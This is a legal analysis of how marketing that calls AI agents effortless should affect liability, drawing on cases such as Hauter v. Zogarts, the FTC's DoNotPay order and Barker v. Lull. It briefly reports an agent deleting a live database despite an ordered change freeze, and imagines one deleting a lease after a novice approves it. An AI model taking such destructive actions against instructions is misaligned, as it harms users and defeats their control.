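# How marketing claims of effortlessness should shape liability for autonomous software agents

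## What is sold, what is claimed and what the law asks

A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out requests by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Programmers had these tools first, but by 2026 several companies were selling them to people with no technical training, often with an effortlessness claim, meaning a statement that the product needs no skill, training or supervision. Agents sometimes cause damage. SFist (2025) reported that in July 2025 the agent of Replit, a California coding platform, deleted an investor's live database although he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

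Products liability law usually decides who pays for harm from a product. *Products Liability* (2014), a Congressional Research Service overview, describes it as the civil liability of a manufacturer or seller for injury that a product causes to the person or property of a buyer or a third party. Courts have long weighed advertising in such cases, including ones about golf trainers, roasting pans, drugs and cars. Software agents complicate the matter because the buyer who believes the advertisement is also the person the seller relies on to catch the mistakes.

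### One ordinary task

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched an agent called Claude Cowork in January 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as a tool for non-technical users and reported that Anthropic's own examples included reorganizing a downloads folder and turning screenshots of receipts into an expense spreadsheet.

The user first gives the program access to a folder. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), the system then plans and carries out the task without waiting for step-by-step prompts, reading, editing and creating files and reporting progress. Most agents work in much the same way. The software sends the user's sentence to a language model, together with a description of the tools the model can call to list a folder, read or write a file, or run a command. The model returns a plan (list the folder, read each image, extract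 the date, shop and amount, write the spreadsheet, sort what is left, remove duplicates) and then a first command, which the software executes. The software adds the result, perhaps a list of several hundred file names, to the text the model already has, and the model produces the next command. One sentence from the user may lead to dozens of these rounds before the model returns a final report.

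A seller can add a permission prompt, which halts the software before it carries out a command, displays the proposed action and waits for a click. Anthropic's current sales page, *Claude Cowork*, states that deleting anything needs the user's approval, and that a user who enables the permission settings will see a plan and can approve it before anything significant happens. Lovable, which sells a tool for building apps by chat, makes no such commitment for its desktop program, which can work on the user's own files. Its *Desktop App Terms* (2026) define an "AI File Action" as any operation that creates, reads, modifies, renames, moves or deletes a local file, and state that such actions "may occur without a separate confirmation step".

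Now suppose the model classes two files with similar names as duplicates and proposes to delete the older of each pair, and one of the older files is the only signed copy of a lease. The user sees a prompt to approve deleting 38 files. A programmer might ask for the list, check whether the command erases files or moves them to the recycle bin, and make a backup first. A novice, meaning a user without the training to foresee or check what the product does, sees a sensible request after a series of sensible steps and approves it. The lease is gone, because delete commands of the kind programmers type generally skip the recycle bin. Overwriting is even harder to notice. If the agent saves the new spreadsheet under the name of an old one, the old one is lost without any visible deletion, and a rule requiring approval for deletions may not cover it.

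### Four kinds of claim

Sellers of these products make four kinds of claims, and the kind matters because the law treats a checkable statement differently from a boast.

Claims that the user needs no skill are the most common. Replit promises "No coding. No tools to learn." in its listing on Apple's App Store and recommends the product to anyone with an idea. Lovable uses the slogan "If you can describe it, you can build it" in *Turn your ideas into apps in minutes* and supports it with customer stories, including one about a Brazilian founder who built a criminal-record search service without ever having written code. Base44, an app and agent builder that the website company Wix operates, offers "No setup, no engineers, no waiting" in *Every builder needs a base*. Anthropic markets Cowork with the line "Say what, not how".

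Some companies also claim that nobody needs to watch the agent. On its Cowork page, Anthropic uses the heading "Claude works when you don't" and says that a scheduled task "runs unattended". According to Base44's *An AI agent that keeps pace*, the company's Superagent runs around the clock "so you don't have to be available". Both companies hedge a little. Anthropic tells customers that the work will be there "for your review" when they come back, and Base44 says its agent keeps going "until the job needs you".

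Safety claims range from precise to nearly empty. Anthropic's "Deleting anything needs your approval" is a statement of fact that one test could disprove. Base44's claim that its agent "only touches what you explicitly allow" is also testable, but it appears under the heading "Secure by design", which is much harder to prove false. Replit writes "SECURE BY DEFAULT" and then names specific features, including a security screening before an app goes live.

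The last kind is vague praise, such as Base44's "Name the job and it's done" or Replit's comparison of its product to a whole team of engineers and designers on demand. Lawyers call this puffery, sales talk too vague or too plainly opinion to count as a promise. "Tell it what to do, it handles the rest", from Base44's *The AI agent that does it all, ready in under a minute*, could pass for puffery, but a customer could also fairly take it to mean that they don't need to check the agent's work.

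The no-skill claims are accurate about obtaining a result, since a person who cannot code can get a working app out of these products, and thousands of people have. But noticing that the result is wrong, or that the next step will destroy something, takes a different skill, which the slogans don't mention.

### What the same companies put in their terms

The terms of service deal with errors at length, and they give the job of noticing them to the user.

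Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning things the software does on the user's behalf. They include the warning that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended", and they tell users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. According to Anthropic, these terms cover Cowork on individual plans. They cap the company's total liability at the fees of the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater, which is $120 for a customer on the cheapest paid plan, at $20 a month.

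Base44's *Terms of Service* (2026) go further, requiring the customer to carry out an independent human review of the accuracy, legality, functionality and security of all generated output before using it, and to back up all data regularly. Base44 caps its liability at twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. If a third party sues, the customer must cover Base44's losses, and for that purpose the platform's actions count as the customer's own. Base44 also tells customers in the terms to treat output as "a mere suggestion", but describes the Superagent on its sales page as "Not a chatbot that suggests things". These statements don't flatly contradict each other, because the terms define output as generated code and applications, and it is doubtful that this covers a message the agent has already sent. The mismatch over personal use is clearer. Base44 advertises the Superagent for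 organizing "your personal life", with the example of booking a wine bar for Friday's dinner, but the terms forbid holders of paid accounts to use the platform for personal, family or household purposes. That clause could matter in court, since many consumer-protection statutes cover only personal and household purchases.

Lovable's desktop terms address deletion most directly. Users who enable file access assume all risks, the company cannot restore deleted or overwritten files, and it accepts no liability for files its software destroys, "whether approved by you or carried out autonomously". Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) makes the user solely responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. It makes an exception for lost customer data where the company was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. It caps liability at the previous twelve months' fees with no minimum, so the cap for someone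 on the free plan is zero.

Replit's guidance for customers shows the strain best. In explaining how it divides responsibility with users, Replit says that they own the agent's code and answer for it, that they should "Read what it wrote", and that each approval should be "a real review, not a click-through". This is good advice for a programmer, but Replit also promises a first app with "no coding experience required" in a tutorial. In a guide for beginners, it suggests describing the symptom to the agent when something breaks "instead of trying to diagnose the code". A user who follows the beginners' advice cannot do the review Replit asks for.

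Liability caps and "as is" clauses are ordinary in the software business, and a company charging $20 a month could hardly insure every customer's files without limit. These clauses apply only as far as the law permits, which depends on the legal category of the customer's complaint.

### The legal ideas

A user who sues a seller for negligence has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, which means showing what it did or left undone and that a careful company would have acted otherwise. Strict liability removes that burden. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a person injured by a product generally has to prove instead that the defendant sold the product and sells such products commercially, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason courts give for strict liability is that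 a business is often better able to bear the loss. US courts adopted it fairly late. Before the 1960s, according to *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*, an injured buyer could sue in contract, where recovery stopped at repair or replacement, or in tort (the law of civil wrongs), where negligence was hard to prove.

Strict liability therefore depends on what counts as a defect. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* distinguishes three kinds: manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. It is published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow.

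- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as one bottle in a million with a crack. Software copies perfectly, so this kind will seldom matter for agents.
- A design defect is a danger in the plan itself, present in every copy. Courts use two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and courts usually judge that against a safer design the maker could feasibly have used. An agent that erases files outright, when it could have moved them to a recycle bin for thirty days, is an obvious candidate.
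- Failure to warn is liability for not telling users about a danger, or for telling them inadequately. The sentence in Lovable's terms about unrecoverable files is a warning of sorts, and a court might ask how many users ever see it.

Misrepresentation is a false statement of a material fact that someone relies on and is harmed by. Lies qualify, and careless falsehoods often do too. Some US states also hold a seller liable for an innocent falsehood in public advertising if it leads to physical injury. A warranty is a promise about the product that contract law enforces. An express warranty is a seller's statement about the product that becomes part of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". An implied warranty comes with the sale itself, and the main one is that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Sellers can usually disclaim an implied warranty with clear wording.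 Express warranties are harder to disclaim, although a contract that declares itself the entire agreement, as Base44's and Lovable's both do, may keep earlier statements out of the case.

Sellers can point to the user's conduct. Misuse is use that the maker neither intended nor could reasonably foresee, and it can reduce or defeat a claim. Foreseeable carelessness is generally not misuse, but it can count as comparative fault, under which a court divides the loss by shares of blame. If rebuilding the lost files costs $10,000 and a jury puts 40% of the blame on the user for keeping no backup, the user recovers $6,000. In many states, a user who bears more than half the blame recovers nothing.

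Finally, under the economic loss rule, US tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss from a defective product, which leaves the buyer with whatever the contract provides. A buyer can sue in tort if a ladder collapses and breaks their leg, but has a contract claim if the ladder is merely useless. Tort law also covers damage to the buyer's other property, but US courts disagree on whether deleted files count as property for this purpose. It is also disputed whether software is a "product" at all.

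### Standard or promise

Does a claim that users need no expertise change what counts as a defect, an adequate warning or a misuse? Or does it only create a separate promise by the seller?

If a claim of effortlessness is treated only as a promise, a court asks whether it was specific enough to count as a statement of fact, whether it formed part of the bargain and whether it was false. The court judges the design and the warnings as though the advertisement did not exist. This makes some sense, because every copy of the agent is the same and it would be odd if the design were defective only for buyers who had seen the slogan.

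The case for the wider effect starts with the seller's choice of customers. A company that advertises to people who cannot code knows that they cannot check code, so a design that is safe only with expert checking looks worse under either test. Its advertising also partly shapes what the ordinary consumer expects. Its warnings have to make sense to a novice who has just read that there is nothing to learn. It is highly foreseeable that such a user will approve a deletion without understanding it, which weakens a misuse defence and probably reduces the user's share of the blame.

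The choice also determines how much the terms of service matter. A seller can use its disclaimers and liability cap to defend against a claim for a broken promise, but US courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses when a defective product is alleged to have caused bodily injury. Most of the losses agents cause are of files and money, though, and the economic loss rule may limit users to a contract claim for those. The contract for the cheapest Cowork plan caps liability at $120.

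## When a sales claim counts as a promise: the Golfing Gizmo and DoNotPay

Long before software agents, courts had to decide when a seller's cheerful claim to beginners becomes a promise the seller is liable for breaking. The Supreme Court of California gave one of the clearest answers in *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a case about a backyard golf toy.

The Golfing Gizmo was a training device for unskilled golfers. An elastic cord was looped over two metal pegs driven into the lawn about 25 inches apart, and a 21-foot cotton cord tied to its middle held a regulation golf ball. A well-hit ball flew out and sprang back. According to the instructions, a ball that came back on the left meant a right-hander had sliced it, one that came back on the right meant a hook, and a "topped" ball would not come back at all. On the carton and the cover of the instruction booklet, the seller urged players to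 "drive the ball with full power" and printed the words "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player".

Louise Hauter bought a Gizmo from a catalogue in 1966 as a Christmas present for her thirteen-year-old son, Fred. The next July he set it up in the front yard, following the instructions. His father had shown him how to use it, he had used it about a dozen times, and there was nothing nearby for the ball to bounce off. He took his normal swing with a seven-iron, and the ball hit him on the head. He woke up in pain. He suffered brain damage, and one doctor thought he had become epileptic.

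A safety engineer testified that Fred had hit underneath the ball and caught the cord with his club, so that the ball looped over the club and struck his left temple. A professional golfer deliberately hit some low shots, and his club tangled in the cord and brought the ball back towards him. The sellers did not dispute this evidence. The manufacturer said only that he had bought the rights to the Gizmo from a former professional golfer in 1962 and that it had been on the market since.

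The jury still found for the sellers, unanimously and on every claim. The trial judge then overrode the verdict and entered judgment for the Hauters. A judge may do that only when no substantial evidence supports the verdict, and may not reweigh the evidence. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge and sent the case back for a decision on damages. Juries give no reasons, but the defence had an appealing argument that everybody knows golf is risky and the boy had hit a bad shot. Companies that sell agents can make a similar argument by pointing to their notice that AI can make mistakes.

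### Misrepresentation, warranty and design

The misrepresentation claim rested on section 402B of the Restatement Second of Torts, the American Law Institute's earlier summary of tort law. Under that section, a commercial seller who misstates a material fact about a product to the public, in advertising or on a label, is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement. The seller is liable even if it was honest and careful. The injured person need not be the buyer, which mattered because Fred's mother had bought the Gizmo.

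The court found every element. The label described an important feature of the product, and the safety claim was material because anyone learning golf wants to learn safely. Fred had testified that the safety wording impressed him. The ball hit him while he was using the device as instructed, so the claim was false.

The Institute has since replaced 402B with section 9 of the Restatement Third (1998), which covers fraudulent, negligent and innocent misstatements that cause harm to persons or property. The injured user does not have to prove a product defect, which helps someone whose agent worked as designed but not as advertised. Section 9 doesn't cover purely financial loss, and a user who lost files would still have to persuade the court that files are property. Neither section binds a state's courts until they adopt it.

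The warranty claims came under California's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute that governs sales of goods in nearly every US state. Under older law, buyers had to prove that they had relied on the promise. The code requires only that the seller's statement be "part of the basis of the bargain", and under its official comments a statement is presumed to qualify unless the seller shows good reason why not. Scholars disagreed about whether reliance still mattered, and the court left the question open because Fred had read the label and relied on it. The question would matter in a claim by an agent user who never saw the sales page.

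The sellers also breached the implied warranty, both because the Gizmo did not match the statement on its carton and because it was unfit for its ordinary purpose. The court found it unfit because the sellers had designed and marketed it for "duffers", people who rarely hit the ball solidly, and it was dangerous for them to use.

The court used much the same reasoning to hold that the design was defective, without naming the consumer-expectations or risk-utility test. The danger was greatest when the intended user, "a player of limited ability", used the product normally. The sellers had offered no evidence to rebut this. An agent's maker would certainly offer some, including figures on how rarely the agent deletes the wrong thing and how many users find it useful, so this part of the decision is a weaker precedent than it looks.

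Justice Clark agreed with the result but would have decided the case on the express warranty alone. He called the rest of the majority's discussion "both unnecessary and unpersuasive" and did not explain why. His position matches the narrow view of effortlessness claims, in which a slogan is at most a separate promise. Under that view, a user who had lost files would need to identify a specific promise that the company had broken. The six justices in the majority gave an injured user another basis for a claim, because their design ruling depended on the sellers' choice of customers and would have stood without the label.

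### Errors the seller expected

The sellers' main defence was that the Gizmo was completely safe if the player hit the ball squarely. They argued that a badly hit golf ball is always dangerous, so nobody could reasonably take the label to cover bad shots.

The court answered partly that the danger came from the cord, since a golfer's own ball does not ordinarily wrap itself around the club and strike him on the follow-through. Its other reason bears directly on software agents. The instructions told players how to interpret a hook, a slice and a topped ball, so the sellers, according to the court, "expected their customers to commit the errors that normally plague beginning golfers". A promise that held only for solid shots would almost never have protected anyone, so the court read it as a promise to golfers of every ability. The sellers replied that they had never meant it that way, but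 the court said that a seller's intention is irrelevant and that what counts is what the consumer reasonably believed.

Agent companies make a similar argument when they make users responsible for checking the agent's work. Replit's advice that every approval should be "a real review" resembles the argument that the Gizmo was safe when the player hit the ball squarely. The court used the Gizmo's instructions as evidence of whom the company expected to use it. A lawyer for an injured user could likewise use Replit's guide for beginners as evidence that the company expected customers who could not diagnose code.

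This argument works only if the company made a promise. In *Hauter*, the expected errors determined how far an existing promise reached, but "no coding" is not a promise that nothing will go wrong. In the example of the lost lease, a user approved the deletion of 38 files without understanding what was in them. If the company promised only that deletions would need approval, it kept its promise. The user would have a stronger argument that the prompt was badly designed, since it required a judgment that a beginner could not make.

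### The line at Jack Nicklaus

Some of what the sellers wrote about the Gizmo did not bind them. In the catalogue, they addressed the reader as a possible "duffer and divot digger" and said that after a few hours' practice "you'll be challenging Jack Nicklaus", then the most famous golfer in the world. In a footnote, the court described the Nicklaus line as apparent puffery and compared it to older cases in which sellers had called a jukebox a "good machine" and a fingernail kit "wonderful".

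The Gizmo's effortlessness claim was the boast about Nicklaus, which told unskilled golfers that the product would make up for their lack of skill. The court treated that boast as sales talk, but it held the sellers to their flat statement about what the ball would do. By the same distinction, some of the four kinds of agent claim are sales talk and others are promises.

Safety claims are the most like the Golfing Gizmo's label, especially testable ones such as Anthropic's "Deleting anything needs your approval". How a beginner would read the claim also matters. Suppose Cowork saved a new spreadsheet over an old one without asking. Anthropic could say that overwriting is not deleting, and a programmer might agree. A novice would know only that a file had vanished without a prompt. Under *Hauter*, the company's technical meaning would not settle the matter, and the novice's belief that the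 claim covered the lost file would probably count as reasonable.

Vague safety headings may be riskier for sellers than they seem. The Golfing Gizmo court thought the breadth of "completely safe" brought the statement within section 402B rather than excused it, and it cited earlier decisions against sellers who had called a vaporizer "practically foolproof" and a cosmetic "safe". On that approach, Base44's "Secure by design" and Replit's "SECURE BY DEFAULT" could count as statements of fact, although security is less clearly defined than a promise that a ball will not hit the player, and a company could dispute what it covers.

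It is harder to tell whether a claim that nobody needs to watch counts as a promise. Anthropic's statement that a scheduled task "runs unattended" is literally true, but a court could decide either way on whether a beginner would reasonably conclude from it that it is safe to walk away. The Gizmo's invitation to "drive the ball with full power" was similar, because it made sense only if full power was safe, but the court did not rest its decision on that phrase. Anthropic and Base44 have also qualified their claims, with "for your review" and "until the job needs you", which is more than the Gizmo's sellers did.

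Claims that no skill is needed mostly survive legal challenge. "No coding. No tools to learn." is a statement of fact, unlike the line about Nicklaus, but it is true as far as it goes. It matters indirectly, as evidence that the company made its other promises to people without technical skills, so those promises ought to cover the mistakes such people make.

Replit's comparison of its product to a whole team of engineers and Base44's "Name the job and it's done" are vague praise, and probably puffery under *Hauter*. But the court noted that under the commercial code even an opinion can become a warranty if it is part of the bargain, and it complained of sellers who shrewdly phrase their assertions as opinions. A user who stopped checking because of "Tell it what to do, it handles the rest" would have to rely on those remarks, which are a weak basis for a lawsuit.

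### Small print against a promise

The Gizmo's sellers also argued that they had limited their promise, but they could point only to a drawing in the instructions of a golfer using the device correctly.

Under section 2316 of the commercial code, courts read a seller's promises and disclaimers together where they reasonably can, and the disclaimer gives way where the two conflict. The court added that a seller who wants to limit a warranty must at least use words that clearly tell the buyer which risk they are taking. Judges read such words strictly against the seller, and the buyer must have fair notice of them and agree freely, so the drawing came nowhere near meeting the court's standard.

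Several clauses in the agent companies' terms would also be hard to enforce. If Cowork deleted a folder without asking, Anthropic's general warning about errors would conflict with the specific statement on its sales page, and under *Hauter* the statement should prevail. Lovable's desktop terms are much stronger because they name deletion and overwriting, and Lovable has made no contrary promise about the desktop program. Whether a user who clicked past the terms had fair notice of them is a separate question.

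Agent companies have two protections that the Gizmo's sellers lacked. The first is the entire-agreement clause in terms like Base44's and Lovable's; Gizmo buyers signed nothing. The code's rule on conflicting disclaimers is subject to its rule on complete written contracts, so such a clause may exclude the sales page's promises before a court compares them with the disclaimer.

The other protection is the liability cap, which limits what the company owes for a broken promise without disclaiming the promise itself. Under the commercial code, such limits are presumptively unfair when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is commercial. A customer who lost business records could therefore prove that the company broke an express warranty and still collect only $120. All this also assumes that the code applies, but it was written for goods, and a monthly software subscription may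 not qualify.

### The robot lawyer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can challenge an advertisement before anyone has been hurt and even if there is no contract. In a deception case, it has to show that a claim would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, but not that a particular customer lost money.

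DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer", for $36 every two months or $49.99 a month for small businesses. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, which the agency announced in September 2024, reproduces much of the advertising. DoNotPay told customers they could sue anyone at the press of a button and get "ironclad" demand letters. It also displayed praise that it attributed to the Los Angeles Times, but a high-school student had written it on a site where the newspaper let young people post their own work.

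In the most telling passages, DoNotPay played on its customers' lack of legal training. It warned them that "dealing with legal matters without proper knowledge is not a good idea" and that writing a contract takes a certain level of legal knowledge, then offered its chatbot as a substitute for that knowledge. So by DoNotPay's own account, its customers could not tell a good legal document from a bad one.

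According to the FTC, the product was crude. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot invited further questions or concerns but gave the same irrelevant reply about updating personal details whatever the customer wrote. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, but it did not.

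The agency also alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the legal features worked like a human lawyer. It said the company's staff had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and that the company had employed no lawyers to do so. It also said the underlying technology, which included a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, had not been trained on a comprehensive and current body of US law.

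DoNotPay's lack of testing mattered as much in law as its bad letters. The FTC charged that the company's claims were false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time the representations were made". An advertiser that makes a factual claim without evidence can break the law even if the claim later turns out to be true. This puts a heavier burden on the advertiser than in *Hauter*, where the plaintiffs had to prove the label false.

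The FTC also took a broader view of what counts as a factual claim. The California court would probably have treated "robot lawyer" as puffery, but the FTC read it, together with the rest of the advertising, as a claim that the service "operates like a human lawyer", and asked for proof. Replit's comparison of its product to a team of engineers could be read the same way. "No coding experience required" is also a claim about who can use the product, so the natural way to test it would be trials with people who can't code. A careful regulator would want some of those trials to include an agent about to do something destructive, to see whether the beginners noticed.

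DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, approved 5–0 and issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming that a product performs a professional service like a professional in the field unless the company has competent and reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. Professional services under the order include engineering and computer services. The order binds only DoNotPay and will normally run for 20 years.

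The payment would cover a year's subscription, at $36 every two months, for just under 900 customers. None of it is tied to customers' losses from bad documents, such as a claim that failed because the letter left out important facts. Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the order allows only the Commission to treat the allegations as proven in later litigation. A customer who wanted compensation would have to bring a new case under state law.

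The FTC's order let DoNotPay keep its product much the same. In its replies to public comments, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the Commission rejected two requests that would have gone further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted DoNotPay to clearly warn that its legal advice might be inaccurate, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after release. The Commission answered that a ban on unsupported claims was enough. This makes sense for an advertising case, but it means a company can comply by toning down its marketing. Applied to an agent, the same order would remove "no experience needed" from the sales page but leave the delete command unchanged.

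### Two later cases

A later FTC case concerned a product closer to an agent. Air AI sold "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff, along with business coaching and licences to resell the service. In August 2025 the FTC filed a complaint alleging that the company had promised buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months. Buyers who did not earn a set amount, typically two or three times their investment, were supposed to get a full refund, but the company rarely paid one. Some customers, many of them small-business owners, lost as much as $250,000.

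The case was mainly about money-making promises and only partly about what the software could do. Its outcome shows how little an injured customer may recover. The FTC negotiated an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. The operators are to pay $50,000, a fifth of what a single customer may have lost, and the settlement bans them from selling business opportunities. The FTC announced the settlement on March 24, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). It takes effect only when a federal judge in Arizona signs it, which the FTC requested in its *Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction*.

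The Commission has kept bringing such cases under a chair who is wary of regulating AI. In August, the FTC (2026) made Cox Media Group and two other firms pay $930,000 in total over an AI marketing service they had allegedly misdescribed. The chair, Andrew Ferguson, had opposed an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency cancelled that order in 2025. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that Ferguson objected to punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general tool. That objection does not cover a developer's false statements about its own product, and Ferguson was among the five commissioners who approved the DoNotPay order.

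At a Reuters event in September 2026, Ferguson also rejected the idea that companies can blame their agents. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," the chair said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. On this principle, a florist who bought an agent because no experience was needed, and who tells it to do something, also answers to customers for what it does.

Private users have begun to sue over advertising as well. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes the complaint in Craddock v. OpenAI, filed in federal court in northern California on July 7, 2026. The plaintiff owns a bridal design business and bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025. She says OpenAI presented the product as a capable business assistant that could give reliable advice and draft usable documents. She sent manufacturers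 confidentiality agreements that ChatGPT had written, and later concluded that the agreements were incomplete and inconsistent, leaving her designs exposed.

She is suing for negligent and intentional misrepresentation, failure to warn, breach of contract and violations of California and Colorado consumer law. Section 402B would be little use to her because nobody was physically hurt, so for misrepresentation she has to show that OpenAI was careless or dishonest, which Fred Hauter did not have to do. She also describes a session in July 2025, from midnight to five in the morning, in which she questioned the chatbot's truthfulness and had it "sign" contracts promising to tell the truth. Her contract claim depends partly on that signature, which is odd because the promise came from the product rather than from anyone at the company. The signature may also weaken her case on reliance, because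 asking for a signed pledge of honesty suggests she already had doubts.

Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that the court will have to consider whether the plaintiff used the product properly and whether warnings such as "AIs make mistakes" were sufficient. Under *Hauter*, such a notice is weak against a specific promise because it does not tell buyers which risk they are taking. But "assistant" is not much of a promise, and the plaintiff will need to find a firmer one in OpenAI's advertising. The case went to Magistrate Judge Alex Tse in San Francisco, and there is no reported ruling yet.

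Eight state attorneys general made related arguments about the same product in separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. They alleged, among other things, that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

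## When a design is defective: an untrained loader operator and a roasting pan

An order against a misleading advertisement can leave the product unchanged, but a design-defect claim challenges the product itself, and the injured person doesn't have to show that the seller promised anything. Three years after the golf-toy case, the Supreme Court of California set out two tests for such claims in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), and several other states adopted them. The case arose from a construction accident that the manufacturer blamed on the operator, who had very little training.

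### The substitute operator

Ray Barker worked on a building site at the University of California, Santa Cruz. One day in August 1970, Bill Dalton, who regularly operated the site's high-lift loader, called in sick, and Barker took over. He had run the loader only a few times, after limited instruction from Dalton.

The loader worked like a large forklift. It weighed about 17,000 pounds and could raise 5,000 pounds to a height of 32 feet, but it was only eight feet wide. A lever between the operator's legs kept the load level on sloping ground, and the operator could lock it by hand. The loader had no seat belt, roll bar or "park" setting.

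Barker had to lift a load of lumber to the second storey of a building from ground that sloped sharply in several directions. During the lift he felt some vibration, and workers who thought the load was tipping shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and as he scrambled away a piece of falling lumber hit him and seriously injured him.

Dalton later testified for the defence that he had stayed away because he knew the loader was unsuitable for that day's lifts and was frightened of them. He had told his supervisor that they needed a crane on the slope, but the supervisor had not agreed to get one. Dalton knew from experience when to keep off the machine, which Barker had not yet had the chance to learn.

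Barker sued both Lull, which made the loader, and the company that had leased it out. His main expert testified that the machine was too narrow to be stable with a high load and should have had outriggers, arms that extend from the sides and brace against the ground. Barker argued that with a seat belt and a roll bar he could have stayed in the cab. His witnesses also criticized the levelling lever, which an operator could easily bump by accident.

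The defence experts disputed each point. They said no competing loader with a similar reach had outriggers, though one expert conceded that a competitor offered them as an option on a model that lifted to 40 feet. They also said that seat belts would have slowed an operator's escape, that the loader was stable on suitable ground, and that an experienced user should have known it could not replace a crane. They blamed the accident on Barker's inexperience and suggested that he had failed to lock the lever or set the hand brake.

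The jury found for the defendants by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court of California reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to decide whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". Jurors could have taken "unreasonably dangerous" to mean that the loader had to be exceptionally dangerous, or more dangerous than the average buyer supposed. "Intended use" was also wrong because the law also covers uses that the maker could reasonably foresee. The jury might have thought that Lull never intended a relatively inexperienced worker to operate the loader, even though it could have foreseen that one would. The court left the question of whether the loader was defective for a retrial.

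The seller of a software agent would find Lull's defence much harder to use. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Lull advertised its loader as easy to drive. A company that advertises an agent as needing no experience makes inexperienced people its intended users, which leaves it mainly with an argument about comparative fault.

### Two ways to prove a defect

According to the Supreme Court of California, a design is defective under the consumer-expectations test if the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The plaintiff has to prove this, but circumstantial evidence can be enough, even if nobody can identify the part that failed. The court traced the test to warranty law, on the theory that a manufacturer who puts a product on the market implies that it will do its job safely.

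Under the risk-utility test, which the court called risk-benefit, a jury can find a design defective even if it met everyone's expectations. The jury weighs the design's benefits against its danger. It may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer.

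Under this test the plaintiff has to prove only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and it loses if the jury can't decide. The court put this burden on the manufacturer because it knows most about the cost and feasibility of alternatives. The jury judges with hindsight, so a company that took every reasonable precaution may still lose.

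In a footnote, the court described consumer expectations as a floor for the manufacturer's responsibility rather than a ceiling. It had earlier allowed a claim over a power mower with an unguarded hole that any buyer could see. Sellers of agents warn that AI makes mistakes, and most users probably expect some. In California, that expectation alone would not protect a seller whose agent carried a danger that a cheap change could have removed.

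A plaintiff may need very little evidence, as in the Supreme Court of California's *Campbell v. General Motors Corp* (1982). Florence Campbell was riding a San Francisco city bus when a sharp turn threw her from her seat to the other side of the bus. The other forward-facing seats had a grab bar in front of them, but hers did not. She offered photographs of the bus, her own testimony and her husband's account of her health since the fall, and the trial judge ended the case after this evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Because bus travel is a common experience, jurors could judge the safety of the bus and infer, without an expert, that a bar within reach would have prevented the injury. That inference shifted the burden to General Motors under the risk-utility test. An agent user could build a similar case from a screenshot of the approval prompt and evidence that there was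 no way to undo the deletion.

### When ordinary users have no idea what to expect

Some accidents are too technical for jurors to judge by their everyday sense of safety. In January 1984 a skidding Datsun hit Terri Soule's Camaro near the left front wheel. She said the wheel had collapsed and driven the floor up into her feet, breaking both ankles. GM said the force of the collision alone had broken them. Experts for each side argued about welds, frame design and crash tests. The jury, instructed on both tests, awarded her $1.65 million.

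In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge should not have given the consumer-expectations instruction. That test applies only when users' everyday experience lets jurors conclude that a design fell below minimum safety assumptions, whatever experts think of its merits. Drivers have no such assumptions about how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision, so the jury should have weighed only the design's risks and benefits. The court upheld the award anyway, because the trial had consisted almost entirely of experts disputing the design's merits and the wrong instruction had probably made no difference.

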